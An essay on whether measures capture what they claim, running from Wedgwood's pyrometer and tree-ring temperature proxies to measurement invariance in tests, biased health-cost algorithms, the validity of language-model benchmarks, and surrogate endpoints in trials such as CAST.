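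Wedgwood's critics had several alternatives. The French chemist Guyton de Morveau built a pyrometer in which an expanding platinum rod pushed a lever. Chemistry World's *Taming the fiery heat of kiln and furnace* reports that it showed Wedgwood's scale needed serious revision. Others dropped hot objects into ice or water and calculated the objects' original temperature from how much ice melted or how much the water warmed. Pouillet made an air thermometer out of platinum. But nobody had shown that platinum expands evenly at such high temperatures, or that hot metal gives up the same amount of heat for each degree it cools. Chang argues that each method was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with one another.

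Estimates of silver's melting point from platinum rods, melting ice and compressed air varied widely, from 1,000 to 2,233 °F. But none was anywhere near the clay's 4,717 °F, and I think chemists were right to count this against the clay. These methods depend on different physical processes, so if each went wrong at high temperatures, there is no obvious reason why they should all have gone wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts.

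Wedgwood went on using the pyrometer in his own factory and reported that it met his expectations. This isn't surprising, since a potter mostly needs to know whether today's kiln is as hot as last week's, and he can compare them without knowing either temperature in Fahrenheit.

### Is it still temperature?

Wedgwood could have left his clay scale unconnected to any other if it worked in the factory, and the American physicist Percy Bridgman would probably have approved. Bridgman created pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him. Every existing gauge failed at these pressures, so he had to keep devising new ones. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he argued that a concept is nothing more than the set of operations we use to measure it, a view called operationalism. Measuring a table with a ruler and measuring the distance to the moon by timing a beam of light are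 different operations, so strictly they involve two concepts of length. Bridgman let scientists use one name for both if the results matched wherever both methods worked, but only as a practical convenience.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Chang reviews objections to the view that the method of measurement defines the concept. One is that the method would then be valid automatically, so nobody could ask whether shrinking clay really measures temperature. Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, also objected that science would end up with an endless number of concepts, one for each instrument, when it aims to connect phenomena under a few.

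Chang's own objection starts from the fact that people wanted to translate Wedgwood's degrees into Fahrenheit. They had no agreed theory of temperature and no thermometer that covered both ranges. But they knew that objects reach kiln heat by more of the same heating that warms them in a kitchen, that they cool again in cold air, and that burning more fuel produces more heat. Everyday use had settled this much, though it left a good deal about furnace temperatures undecided, as Waismann's open texture would lead us to expect. The chemist John Frederic Daniell used such knowledge against Wedgwood. Every chemist who worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it turns bright red. The little extra fuel and draught this takes couldn't account for a melting point more than four times as high as red heat.

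Chang therefore distinguishes three ways of extending a concept. A semantic extension gives it some meaning in the new domain. An operational extension does this by specifying procedures and the results they must have there. For example, putting a hotter object in contact with a cooler one must warm the cooler one. A metrological extension supplies a method of measurement. Asking whether a new method measures the right thing makes sense only if the concept already has some other meaning in the new domain. The question therefore makes sense for temperature inside a kiln but not for reading ability in horses, where the concept has no other meaning.

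Chang then says a new method should fit whatever the concept already means in the new domain and agree with the old method wherever both can be used. Wedgwood meant his silver to provide that agreement, but Chang compares it to "a bridge made of three twisted planks", and the melting points Wedgwood reported above the old method's range conflicted with what Daniell's chemists knew.

When no single method is secure, Chang thinks that several can support one another, which he calls mutual grounding. The platinum and ice methods, for example, each gain credibility by agreeing with the other. Chang offers this as a guide for improving measurements over time. It would be circular as a proof, and several methods can share an error. He compares the process to Otto Neurath's sailors, who must rebuild their ship at sea using the planks they have. The process went well for temperature. Machin recounts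 in *Evolution of temperature measurement* that thermodynamics later put thermometry on a sound physical footing, and that practical scales converged with it from the late 1880s.

### Tree rings and past summers

Mutual grounding works when someone can bring a second instrument to the same furnace. Nobody can take a thermometer to the twelfth century, so climate scientists rely on proxies such as tree rings. Near the northern or upper limit of the forest, trees form denser wood in warm summers. Researchers compare the maximum density of each year's late-season wood, $D$, with weather records from roughly the last 130 years, and fit a relation such as

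$$T = a + bD$$

They then apply it to rings that grew centuries before those records began. This works only if the relation was the same then.

The relationship between tree rings and temperature seemed to change at many sites within the period of the weather records. In *On the 'Divergence Problem' in Northern Forests*, D'Arrigo, Wilson and colleagues review the evidence that since about the mid-twentieth century, many northern trees have indicated cooler temperatures than thermometers recorded. The best-known study, by Keith Briffa and colleagues in 1998, used tree-ring data from 314 sites. Its smoothed regional averages fell below the measured temperatures by more than one standard deviation, and some by more than two.

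Researchers have proposed many causes for the divergence, and each has different implications for the past. If warm summers now dry out the soil, or growth stops responding above some temperature, the same could have happened in an earlier warm period. For example, if wood density rises with temperature only up to 12 °C, researchers would estimate a medieval summer of 13 °C as 12 °C, and nothing in the wood would reveal the error. But industrial haze blocking sunlight, or damage to the ozone layer, wouldn't have affected medieval trees. The divergence could also come partly from how researchers process the data, in which case they can correct it.

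The latest work, *Exorcizing Divergence in Tree‐Ring Density Along the Rocky Mountains* (Kunz, Torbenson and colleagues, 2026), supports this last explanation for part of the divergence. The team sampled at least fifty living trees at each of nine sites from Utah and Colorado to the Arctic. When they followed the 1998 method, temperatures estimated from the trees were more than 1 °C below thermometer readings by 2020. To remove the effect of ageing, researchers fit a curve to each tree's ring measurements and keep only the departures from it, but the curve can also remove a century of warming. Kunz and colleagues next used a method designed to avoid this, and replaced the fixed April–September season with the months that mattered most at each site, from May–August in the far north to August alone at the two southernmost sites.

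The table shows, in °C, how far the trend in the trees fell short of the trend in daily maximum temperatures between 1951 and 2020.

| Method | Northern sites | Southern sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 curve, April–September | 1.49 | 1.14 |
| New curve, April–September | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| New curve, best months for each site | 0.33 | 0.12 |

Two choices reduce the risk that the team kept adjusting the method until the tree data matched the thermometer readings. They chose the months using only changes from one year to the next, which contain no long-term trend, and they scaled the tree data to temperatures from before 1951. But they had modern temperatures to compare the curves with, and there are no thermometer readings for medieval summers. The method would be more convincing if the same choices, fixed in advance, also worked in other regions.

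With the new methods, the long-term trend in the southern Rockies matched measured temperatures, but the trees' wood density had become a less reliable indicator of whether a summer was warm or cool. Across the combined southern sites, the correlation between density and temperature was no longer statistically significant in the 1980s and 1990s. The largest shortfalls in density coincided with droughts. So a reconstruction can get the trend of recent decades right even though the relation it relies on is weakening.

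Kirdyanov, Arzac and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of non-stationary tree growth responses in the forest-tundra and southern taiga*, found a similar contrast in Siberia. At the world's northernmost patch of forest, wood density kept tracking summer temperature as the climate warmed. More than 1,600 km to the south, where July is almost six degrees warmer, the divergence between density and temperature was much stronger. The samples were small, with only 15 density series in the south, ending in 2009. Still, both studies fit the explanation that trees record summer temperature only where cold limits their growth. This may also explain some of the 1998 results, because most of that network's northern Rockies sites were hundreds of metres lower than the new ones, and so probably 1 to 5 °C warmer.

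Researchers discovered divergence by comparing trees with thermometers, so it gives no reason to doubt recent warming. But it does give a reason to suspect that some reconstructions make past warm periods look too cool. A 2004 study by Edward Cook and colleagues, summarised by Skeptical Science, provides some evidence against a large error. It compared a northern group of trees that diverged after the 1960s with a southern group that didn't. Before then, the two groups had tracked each other reasonably well back to the Medieval Warm Period. If medieval warmth had affected the northern trees as recent conditions have, the groups should have separated then too. Either medieval summers weren't warm enough to cause divergence, or its cause is modern. However, two groups of trees are much less independent than platinum and ice, and a drought could distort both records, so comparing trees with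 other kinds of natural record would help.

Recent warming has, in effect, widened the calibrated range at sites where density has kept tracking temperature through the hot summers since 1990. If medieval summers at such a site were no hotter than recent ones, reconstructing them doesn't require extending the scale to new temperatures, although rainfall and other conditions may still have been different. The northernmost Siberian trees and those of the northern Rockies seem to meet this condition. In the southern Rockies, researchers would need independent evidence of how dry each summer was before they could interpret low density as a sign of a cool year.

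## Does the same test measure the same thing in different groups?

Test scores can mislead when something other than the trait being tested affects them, much as drought can make wood density a misleading guide to temperature. Psychologists can't check scores against a direct measurement, the way researchers can check wood density against thermometer readings, so they have to argue for a test's validity in other ways.

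### How to argue that a test is valid

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained how to validate a test when no single outcome is an adequate standard. They imagined a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but someone who says the test measures proneness to anxiety has to address rival explanations. The test might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students also hate failing exams.

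More results can help show whether the test measures anxiety or ambition. Suppose the test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.68 with an existing anxiety questionnaire, and hardly at all with career aims, values or social class. Anxiety would explain all of these results as well as the sweating, while ambition would explain only the sweating. Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the system of laws that connects a construct to other constructs and to observations. They thought we learn what anxiety is by filling in its network, so we don't know precisely what it is while the network has gaps.

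The result of this work is an estimate of how valid a test is. Suppose we define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% of the reliable variation in its scores (0.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that does require creativity, we can tentatively attribute at least 36% of the variation (0.60 squared) to creativity. Creativity's share would then be between 36% and 84%. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed the advice to quantify validity, which leaves the validity of many popular measures unknown.

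The psychologist Samuel Messick later treated all such evidence as bearing on one overall judgement of validity, and described two ways a test can go wrong. It can leave out part of the construct, or its scores can vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. A mathematics test made of long word problems may have the second fault, because a child can fail it by misreading the questions.

How much reading ability affects scores on a mathematics test depends on who takes it. In a class where everyone reads English easily, differences in scores mostly reflect mathematical ability. Among children who arrived in the country last year, the same questions may measure English as much as mathematics. The original validation study compared only fluent readers, so even if it was flawless, its correlations contain little information about what happens when fluency varies.

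### Intercepts and loadings

Psychologists make this precise with a factor model, which treats a person's score as a straight-line function of the construct plus error:

$$X = \tau_g + \lambda_g \xi + \varepsilon$$

Here $\xi$ is the person's level of the construct. The loading $\lambda_g$ is the number of points that one extra unit of the construct adds to the score in group $g$. The intercept $\tau_g$ is the expected score of someone in that group whose construct level is zero, and $\varepsilon$ is error that averages to zero.

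Measurement invariance means that people with the same level of the construct have the same expected score whichever group they belong to. Researchers usually test for it in three steps:

- Configural invariance requires the same structure, so that the same subtests go with the same constructs in every group. It fails if word problems go with arithmetic in one group and with reading in another.
- Metric invariance adds equal loadings, so that a given difference in ability is worth the same number of points everywhere.
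- Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, and only then do equally able people from different groups have the same expected score.

Suppose a reading test written in England includes a passage about cricket. English and American children read equally well, and we scale ability to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both countries. The loading is 10 in both, but the intercept is 50 in England and 47 in the United States, because American children don't know cricket terms like "wicket". English children then average 50 and American children 47, despite their equal reading ability.

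If the error has a standard deviation of 5, scores correlate at 0.89 with ability in each country. A school in either country that checked the test against how well its own pupils read would conclude that the test was excellent, and it would be right about comparisons among those pupils. But if every child who scores below 40 gets extra lessons, about 27% of the American children and only 19% of the English children will get them.

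The two averages alone can't reveal the problem. If $\kappa_g$ is the average ability in group $g$, and the loadings are equal, the gap between groups A and B is

$$\bar{X}_A - \bar{X}_B = (\tau_A - \tau_B) + \lambda(\kappa_A - \kappa_B)$$

An ability difference of 0.3 standard deviations would also produce a gap of three points. Researchers can often tell the explanations apart by comparing the gap on separate parts of the test, because a real difference in ability should produce the largest gaps on the parts that depend most on ability. The table divides the imaginary reading test into four passages whose loadings add up to 10.

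| Passage | Loading | Gap if English children read better by 0.3 | Gap if only the cricket intercept differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 4 | 1.2 | 0 |
| A market | 3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A fox | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Cricket | 1 | 0.3 | 3.0 |

But a test can pass this check and still be biased. If something else, such as an unfamiliar page layout, lowered American children's scores on the four passages by 1.2, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 points, the results would look exactly like a difference in reading ability. The passages could agree with one another and all be wrong, as with Regnault's air thermometers. Ruling that out requires evidence from outside the test.

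### Are later generations more intelligent?

For much of the twentieth century, each generation in many countries outscored the one before on the same intelligence tests. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect. In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) asked whether the rising scores reflect rising intelligence.

The study covered five tests. It used new Dutch data for an adult intelligence test from 1967 to 1999, an aptitude test from 1984 to 1995 and a children's test from 1982 to 1993, and reanalysed two earlier studies by other researchers. Multigroup confirmatory factor analysis fits the factor model to the older and younger cohorts together. If requiring the same loadings and intercepts in both cohorts makes the fit much worse, the test isn't invariant between them.

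Measurement invariance did not hold across cohorts. Some but not all subtests showed what psychologists call uniform bias, which means the intercept differs while the loading stays the same. On those subtests, equally able people from different generations would have different expected scores, and the difference would be the same for weak and strong test-takers.

Flynn gave an example of how this could happen. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, someone in 1900 might have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The test gives full credit for saying that both are mammals. People who have spent longer at school are more used to sorting things into scientific categories, so they could score higher on such questions even if they reason no better about anything else.

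The result shows that the size of the rise in scores can't be taken as the size of a rise in ability, though the abilities could have risen too. It doesn't rule out using the tests to compare two people born in the same year, since both share their generation's intercepts.

Many researchers object that requiring equal intercepts would rule out almost every test. Full invariance is especially rare in comparisons between many countries. With thousands of test-takers, a statistical check will reject it over differences far too small to matter. The usual reply is that partial invariance may be enough, as Barbara Byrne, Richard Shavelson and Bengt Muthén argued in 1989. Researchers let the intercepts of the biased parts differ and use the invariant parts to compare the groups. In the cricket example, the other three passages show no gap, so researchers would correctly conclude that the children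 read equally well.

The amount of invariance needed depends on the comparison. Ranking English children against one another requires none. Testing whether an extra year of school goes with the same rise in reading ability in both countries requires equal loadings but not equal intercepts. Comparing average ability requires equal loadings and at least some equal intercepts. The size of the violation matters too, and a difference of 0.1 points would hardly change who gets extra lessons.

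I find this reply convincing as long as someone has a good reason for trusting the parts they treat as invariant. The scores alone can't fully justify that trust. The gaps of 0, 0, 0 and 3 would also fit a world in which the cricket passage is fair, English children read better by three standard deviations, and the other passages favour Americans by 12, 9 and 6 points. Nobody would believe this, both because it is much more complicated and because we know that English children are more familiar with cricket. But if two passages had suggested one conclusion and two another, we would have had to rely on what we knew about the passages. Wicherts and colleagues found bias in only some subtests, so the rest might support a fairer comparison of generations, provided they don't agree because of a shared bias.

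### When cost stands in for need

The same problem arises with proxies that aren't tests. Many US health systems use an algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra attention to people with complex needs. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a widely used algorithm of this kind at a large academic hospital. Their main sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

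The algorithm predicted each patient's future health-care costs, which its developers used as a proxy for health need. Sicker people usually cost more, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. In the factor model's terms, cost had a lower intercept for Black patients. Likely reasons include worse access to care and doctors treating Black patients differently.

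At the same risk score, Black patients were sicker than white patients. The hospital automatically flagged patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and at that threshold Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that if equally sick patients had been equally likely to be flagged, the Black share of flagged patients would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

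An ordinary accuracy check would have missed this bias. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs, so the algorithm predicted cost, its intended target, about equally well for both groups. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias only because they also had other measures of health. One of these, the count of chronic conditions, is imperfect because patients who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses. But that would tend to make Black patients with poor access to care look healthier than they are, and Black patients also had worse laboratory results and blood pressure at the same score.

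Together with the developer, the researchers tried a version that predicted a combination of health and cost instead of the original proxy. In a national dataset of about 3.7 million patients, this version reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at the same score by 84%.

### Language models as test-takers

Bar exams were designed to test people. When a person passes one, we can infer something about legal skills it didn't cover, because people who have the tested skills tend to have the others too. Those correlations are part of the exam's nomological network, and researchers would have to show that they also hold among language models before drawing the same inference about a model that passes.

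Many benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, reuse material from human exams or earlier benchmarks. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 38.2% did this. One example in the paper is the AIME, an American mathematics competition that students sit without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score would therefore not predict how it handles larger numbers. This matters less for students, who will usually have a calculator outside the exam. Human exams also rarely repeat a question in different words, although small changes in wording can change a model's answer.

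Of the papers reviewed, 78.2% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. The sample left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

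Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid as a test of school mathematics, though contamination of the training data has probably inflated scores over time. They are more doubtful about its use as a test of general logical reasoning. A solver also has to understand the text and do the arithmetic, and a total score doesn't separate these skills.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked benchmarks against each other, much as Cronbach and Meehl recommended for anxiety tests. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank models similarly, and more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of these for the main analysis.

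Reasoning and knowledge were hard to tell apart. The study compared two ways of predicting which questions a model would get right. One assigned the model a single ability for a pair of benchmarks, and the other assigned it a separate ability for each. The study scored the predictions by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Separate abilities improved the AUC by 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. The improvement was 0.062 when one benchmark measured refusal of harmful requests and the other refusal of harmless ones, so the method can separate abilities that do differ.

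General ability may explain the link between reasoning and knowledge in these language models, so the link doesn't show that the two are the same thing. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and a large, well-trained model tends to do better at almost everything. Age links shoe size and reading in children in the same way. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove general ability from the comparison. Among models of similar strength, reasoning and knowledge might not rise together.

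Sharing a format also predicted similar rankings between benchmarks, about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did. When the team distinguished only between benchmarks that use another language model as the judge and those that don't, sharing a concept no longer predicted more similar rankings. So two scores can agree because both depend on what a judging model rates highly, such as a certain style of answer.

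BBQ, a widely used benchmark of social bias, may measure reasoning ability more than bias. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't say. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly. BBQ accuracy ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks, with an average correlation that was 0.15 higher (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Yet companies that release a model often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias.

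One weakness of the comparison is that the bias benchmarks also agree poorly with each other, which makes them a poor standard. But an earlier factor analysis also grouped BBQ with reasoning, and the content of the questions makes this plausible. In another benchmark, models predict from people's race, gender, age and education whether they earn more than $50,000, and score worse if their predictions differ between groups. A model that knows more about actual inequality may therefore look more biased.

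A test can also work differently for stronger and weaker models. Running a full benchmark is expensive, so some researchers predict the total score from a small subset of the questions. König and colleagues point to evidence that these predictions fail for the best models. Someone who uses the subset to choose a model could therefore overlook the best one, even if the subset had worked well for every model tested before.

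### Measuring novelty or hostility in text

Researchers also use language models to measure qualities of people's writing, such as novelty or creativity. They turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and treat the distance between two embeddings as the measure. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue that these distances reflect topic, style and length as well as the quality being measured.

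Suppose we could split an embedding into a part $c$ for the ideas in a scientific paper and a part $z$ for its topic. The usual measure of similarity between two papers, the cosine, would then be

$$\cos(e_1, e_2) = \frac{c_1 \cdot c_2 + z_1 \cdot z_2}{\sqrt{\|c_1\|^2 + \|z_1\|^2}\,\sqrt{\|c_2\|^2 + \|z_2\|^2}}$$

Let the topic part have length 3 and the ideas part length 1. Two papers on the same topic with unrelated ideas ($c_1 \cdot c_2 = 0$) have a similarity of 0.9, while two papers that apply the same idea to unrelated topics have a similarity of 0.1. If low similarity were used as a sign of novelty, a paper that borrowed its idea from another topic would seem far more original than one with an unrelated idea on the same topic.

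Li and colleagues examined 17 influential papers that propose measures of social concepts. Eleven properly showed that their measure was stable, but only one properly compared it with an independent measure of the same construct. None fully ruled out that their measure was tracking something else, such as topic or style.

They also tried their own checks on a score for gratitude in short comments. The score was fairly stable across eight versions of the method, but features meant to capture topic could explain 78% of its variation. Those features came from the words in the comments, presumably including "thanks", and by themselves they predicted human labels of gratitude very well. So the 78% may partly reflect gratitude itself, which is hard to separate from a nuisance like topic when the same words indicate both.

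Agreement with human judges also doesn't show that a test measures the same thing in different groups. Li and colleagues give the example of a toxicity score that matches human ratings because both the raters and the model treat African American English as toxic. Writers of that dialect then have a higher intercept, meaning that an equally friendly comment from them gets a worse score. Comparing the score with the ratings can't reveal this, because the raters make the same mistake. A better check would be to rewrite comments in another dialect without changing their meaning and see whether the score changes. Language models can do the rewriting, but someone who knows both dialects would have to confirm that the new version is no more or less hostile than the original.

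## When can a substitute outcome stand in for the one that matters?

Heart attack survivors often have early, extra heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress these beats also save lives. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors tried three drugs on 2,309 survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. In 1,727 of them (75%), one of the drugs suppressed the beats. The trial then randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo.

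Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, turned out to be killing patients. In the final count reported by NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of the 755 patients taking either drug (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs were causing the events that doctors had hoped to prevent. In the preliminary count, 33 patients on the drugs had died of an irregular heartbeat or survived a cardiac arrest, compared with nine on placebo.

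A surrogate is an outcome used to judge a treatment's effect on another outcome that takes longer or costs more to measure. In CAST, the surrogate was extra heartbeats and the target was death. If the trial had recorded only extra heartbeats, the drugs would have appeared to work in three out of four patients.

### What surrogates save

Surrogates are still common. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 17% to 78% of trials use one as the main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition. *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making* (Bujkiewicz, Ciani and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 60% of the new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in the last two decades relied on surrogates.

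Researchers use surrogates partly because the trials can be much smaller. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 5 mmHg in patients whose readings have a standard deviation of 15 mmHg. By the usual formula, a trial with about 190 patients in each group has a 90% chance of detecting this. Suppose the drug also cuts the share of patients who have a stroke during the trial from 2% to 1.5%. A trial would need about 14,400 patients in each group to have the same chance of detecting that.

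Trials with surrogates can also finish sooner. Emerson Chen and colleagues estimated in 2019 that measuring survival instead of tumour growth would lengthen cancer trials by about eleven months, or roughly 12% of the time it takes to develop a cancer drug. If the drug works, that delay matters a great deal to someone with a year to live.

Small, short trials also reveal less about harm. A group of 190 patients would probably include nobody with a side effect that affects one person in a thousand. The FDA's accelerated approval is a compromise that lets a company sell a drug based on a surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, while further trials test whether the benefit is real.

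### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate would have to do to replace the target in a trial. The treatment must affect the surrogate and the target, and the surrogate must predict the target. His last and most demanding criterion is that among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the target must not depend on which treatment they had. If $W$ is the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $Y$ the target, this means

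$$P(Y \mid S, W) = P(Y \mid S)$$

When the condition holds, we can calculate how the target will differ between the treated and untreated groups from the surrogate alone:

$$P(Y \mid W) = \sum_s P(Y \mid S = s)\, P(S = s \mid W)$$

A treatment that doesn't change the surrogate then can't change the target either.

A correlation shows that a surrogate predicts the target, but not that changing the surrogate will change the target. Extra heartbeats might predict death because a badly scarred heart causes both, just as children's shoe size predicts their reading ability because both increase with age. Suppressing the extra beats would then leave the scar, and the risk of death, unchanged. That would explain a drug that had no benefit, but the drugs tested in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) increased deaths.

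### How a better surrogate can mean more deaths

A treatment can do harm even when the surrogate affects the target. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 900 have extra heartbeats. Those 900 have a 4% risk of dying within the year and the other 100 have a 2% risk, so 38 will die. A new drug reduces the number of patients with extra heartbeats to 100. Someone who knows only these risks would forecast 22 deaths, four among the 100 with extra heartbeats and 18 among the 900 without them.

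The forecast could go wrong in at least two ways. The drug might harm patients by another route, for example by adding five percentage points to everyone's risk. Or it might affect only the beats, but in opposite directions in different people. Suppose it stops the beats in the 900 patients who had them and starts them in the other 100, whose hearts are fragile in a way nobody has measured. Extra beats raise the risk for these 100 from 2% to 60%.

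| | Patients with extra beats | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 900 | 38 |
| Drug, as forecast | 100 | 22 |
| Drug that also adds five points to everyone's risk | 100 | 72 |
| Drug that starts beats in the fragile 100 | 100 | 78 |

Both harmful cases are examples of what statisticians call the surrogate paradox. In each, the drug reduces extra heartbeats, and having no extra heartbeats lowers every patient's risk, yet the drug roughly doubles the number of deaths.

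The case of the fragile patients is more surprising because Prentice's condition fails even though the drug affects survival only through the surrogate. Among patients with extra beats, 4% die without the drug and 60% die with it, because the drug changes which patients have extra beats. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) makes the same point about online services. A hidden user trait that affects both short-term engagement and long-term retention can invalidate engagement as a surrogate, even if a change affects retention only through engagement. A company could then make a change that raises engagement but lowers retention.

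The more familiar problem is that a treatment can improve the substitute outcome while directly harming the one that matters. Lower LDL cholesterol normally goes with less heart disease, but Fan, Manzanares and colleagues (2026), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach*, mention some hormone replacement therapies that lower LDL and increase heart disease by other routes.

Checking Prentice's condition requires a trial that records the treatment, the surrogate and the target outcome, and that trial already shows whether the drug works. Researchers want to use the surrogate for the next drug, which may have a different side effect, so a single trial is little evidence that the surrogate will be reliable for it.

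### Patients and trials

Medical statisticians therefore distinguish two associations. The patient-level association tells us whether patients with a better surrogate do better on the target. The trial-level association tells us whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the target more. To estimate it, researchers collect many trials. If $a_i$ is the treatment's effect on the surrogate in trial $i$ and $b_i$ its effect on the target, they fit

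$$b_i = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 a_i + e_i$$

where $e_i$ is whatever the surrogate fails to explain. In the imaginary patients above, the patient-level association was perfectly genuine. It would have taken trials of several drugs to show that some of them reduced beats and increased deaths.

Bujkiewicz and colleagues, writing for a task force of a health-economics society, rank trial-level evidence highest, patient-level evidence next and biological plausibility last. They put trial-level evidence first because people who approve or pay for drugs need to predict a treatment's effect. A plausible mechanism is usually required for accepting a surrogate, but it isn't enough by itself, since suppressing extra heartbeats had a plausible mechanism and still proved unreliable as a surrogate.

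A trial-level correlation can be misleading if researchers calculate it carelessly. In a hundred trials of drugs that do nothing, some treated groups will by chance have healthier patients, so the drugs in those trials will appear to improve both the surrogate and the target. If the surrogate and target correlate at 0.8 among patients, the apparent effects will also correlate at about 0.8 across the trials. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from technology companies, warns that running more experiments doesn't remove this bias when the true effects on the surrogate are weak. Bujkiewicz and colleagues recommend models that estimate both effects together and allow for their shared errors.

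Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses new drugs, is the only agency of its kind to set numerical thresholds for how strong the trial-level correlation should be. It considers a surrogate valid if the lower end of the correlation's 95% confidence interval is at least 0.85, and invalid if the upper end is 0.7 or below. Otherwise, it considers the surrogate's validity unclear.

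This test is strict because each trial counts as only one data point. By the standard formula for a correlation's confidence interval, an observed correlation of 0.95 would need about 15 trials to pass, and one of 0.90 would need about 86. Few diseases have 86 trials of similar drugs. A surrogate can therefore fail because it is poor or because nobody has run enough trials.

Guidance written for Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence suggests that a minimum correlation may be unnecessary. It recommends predicting the new drug's effect on the target and reporting how uncertain that prediction is. A related idea is the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the surrogate that predicts a worthwhile improvement in the target. Suppose past trials predict 8% fewer deaths for each unit of improvement in the surrogate, with a margin of error of six percentage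 points. A drug would then need to improve the surrogate by at least 0.75 units before we could be confident that it prevents any deaths. This approach seems more useful than requiring a minimum correlation, since a mediocre surrogate may still be good enough for a drug with a very large effect on it.

### Tumour growth and survival

Cancer researchers often replace overall survival, the time until a patient dies, with progression-free survival, the time until the tumour grows by a set amount or the patient dies. The evidence for this substitution varies widely across cancers and drugs.

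In 2007, Marc Buyse and colleagues examined ten trials of fluorouracil-based chemotherapy in about 3,000 patients with advanced colorectal cancer. Progression-free and overall survival correlated at 0.82 among patients. Across trials, the treatment effects on the two outcomes correlated at 0.99, with a confidence interval starting at 0.94, which would make progression-free survival a valid surrogate under IQWiG's rule. Without one influential trial, the correlation fell to 0.74 and the interval started at 0.44, which would make its validity unclear.

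A breast cancer trial reported the same year was less encouraging. Kathy Miller and colleagues reported that adding bevacizumab, which blocks the growth of blood vessels, to chemotherapy raised median progression-free survival from 5.9 to 11.8 months. Median overall survival was 26.7 months with bevacizumab and 25.2 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The FDA granted accelerated approval for this use in 2008 and withdrew it in 2011, after further trials found smaller delays in tumour growth and still no clear gain in survival.

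Progression-free survival can also make a good drug look bad. In a 2015 lung-cancer trial by Hossein Borghaei and colleagues, tumours started growing again after a median of 2.3 months on the immunotherapy nivolumab and 4.2 months on chemotherapy. But patients on nivolumab lived for a median of 12.2 months, against 9.4 on chemotherapy. Immunotherapy helps a minority of patients for a long time, which has little effect on the median time to progression. Anyone relying on the relation between progression-free and overall survival established with chemotherapy would have wrongly predicted that the chemotherapy patients would live longer.

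The stage of treatment matters because overall survival includes the time a patient lives after the tumour starts growing again:

$$\text{overall survival} = \text{progression-free survival} + \text{survival after progression}$$

Suppose a drug delays tumour progression by three months but shortens survival after progression by 15%, perhaps because it leaves patients too weak for their next treatment. Patients who have run out of other treatments might otherwise live four months after progression, so they lose 0.6 months and still gain 2.4 months overall. Patients on their first treatment might otherwise live 20 months after progression, so they lose three months and gain nothing overall. Survival can also look similar in both groups because control patients switch to the new drug once their tumours grow. In that case, the drug may work well, but the trial can't show it.

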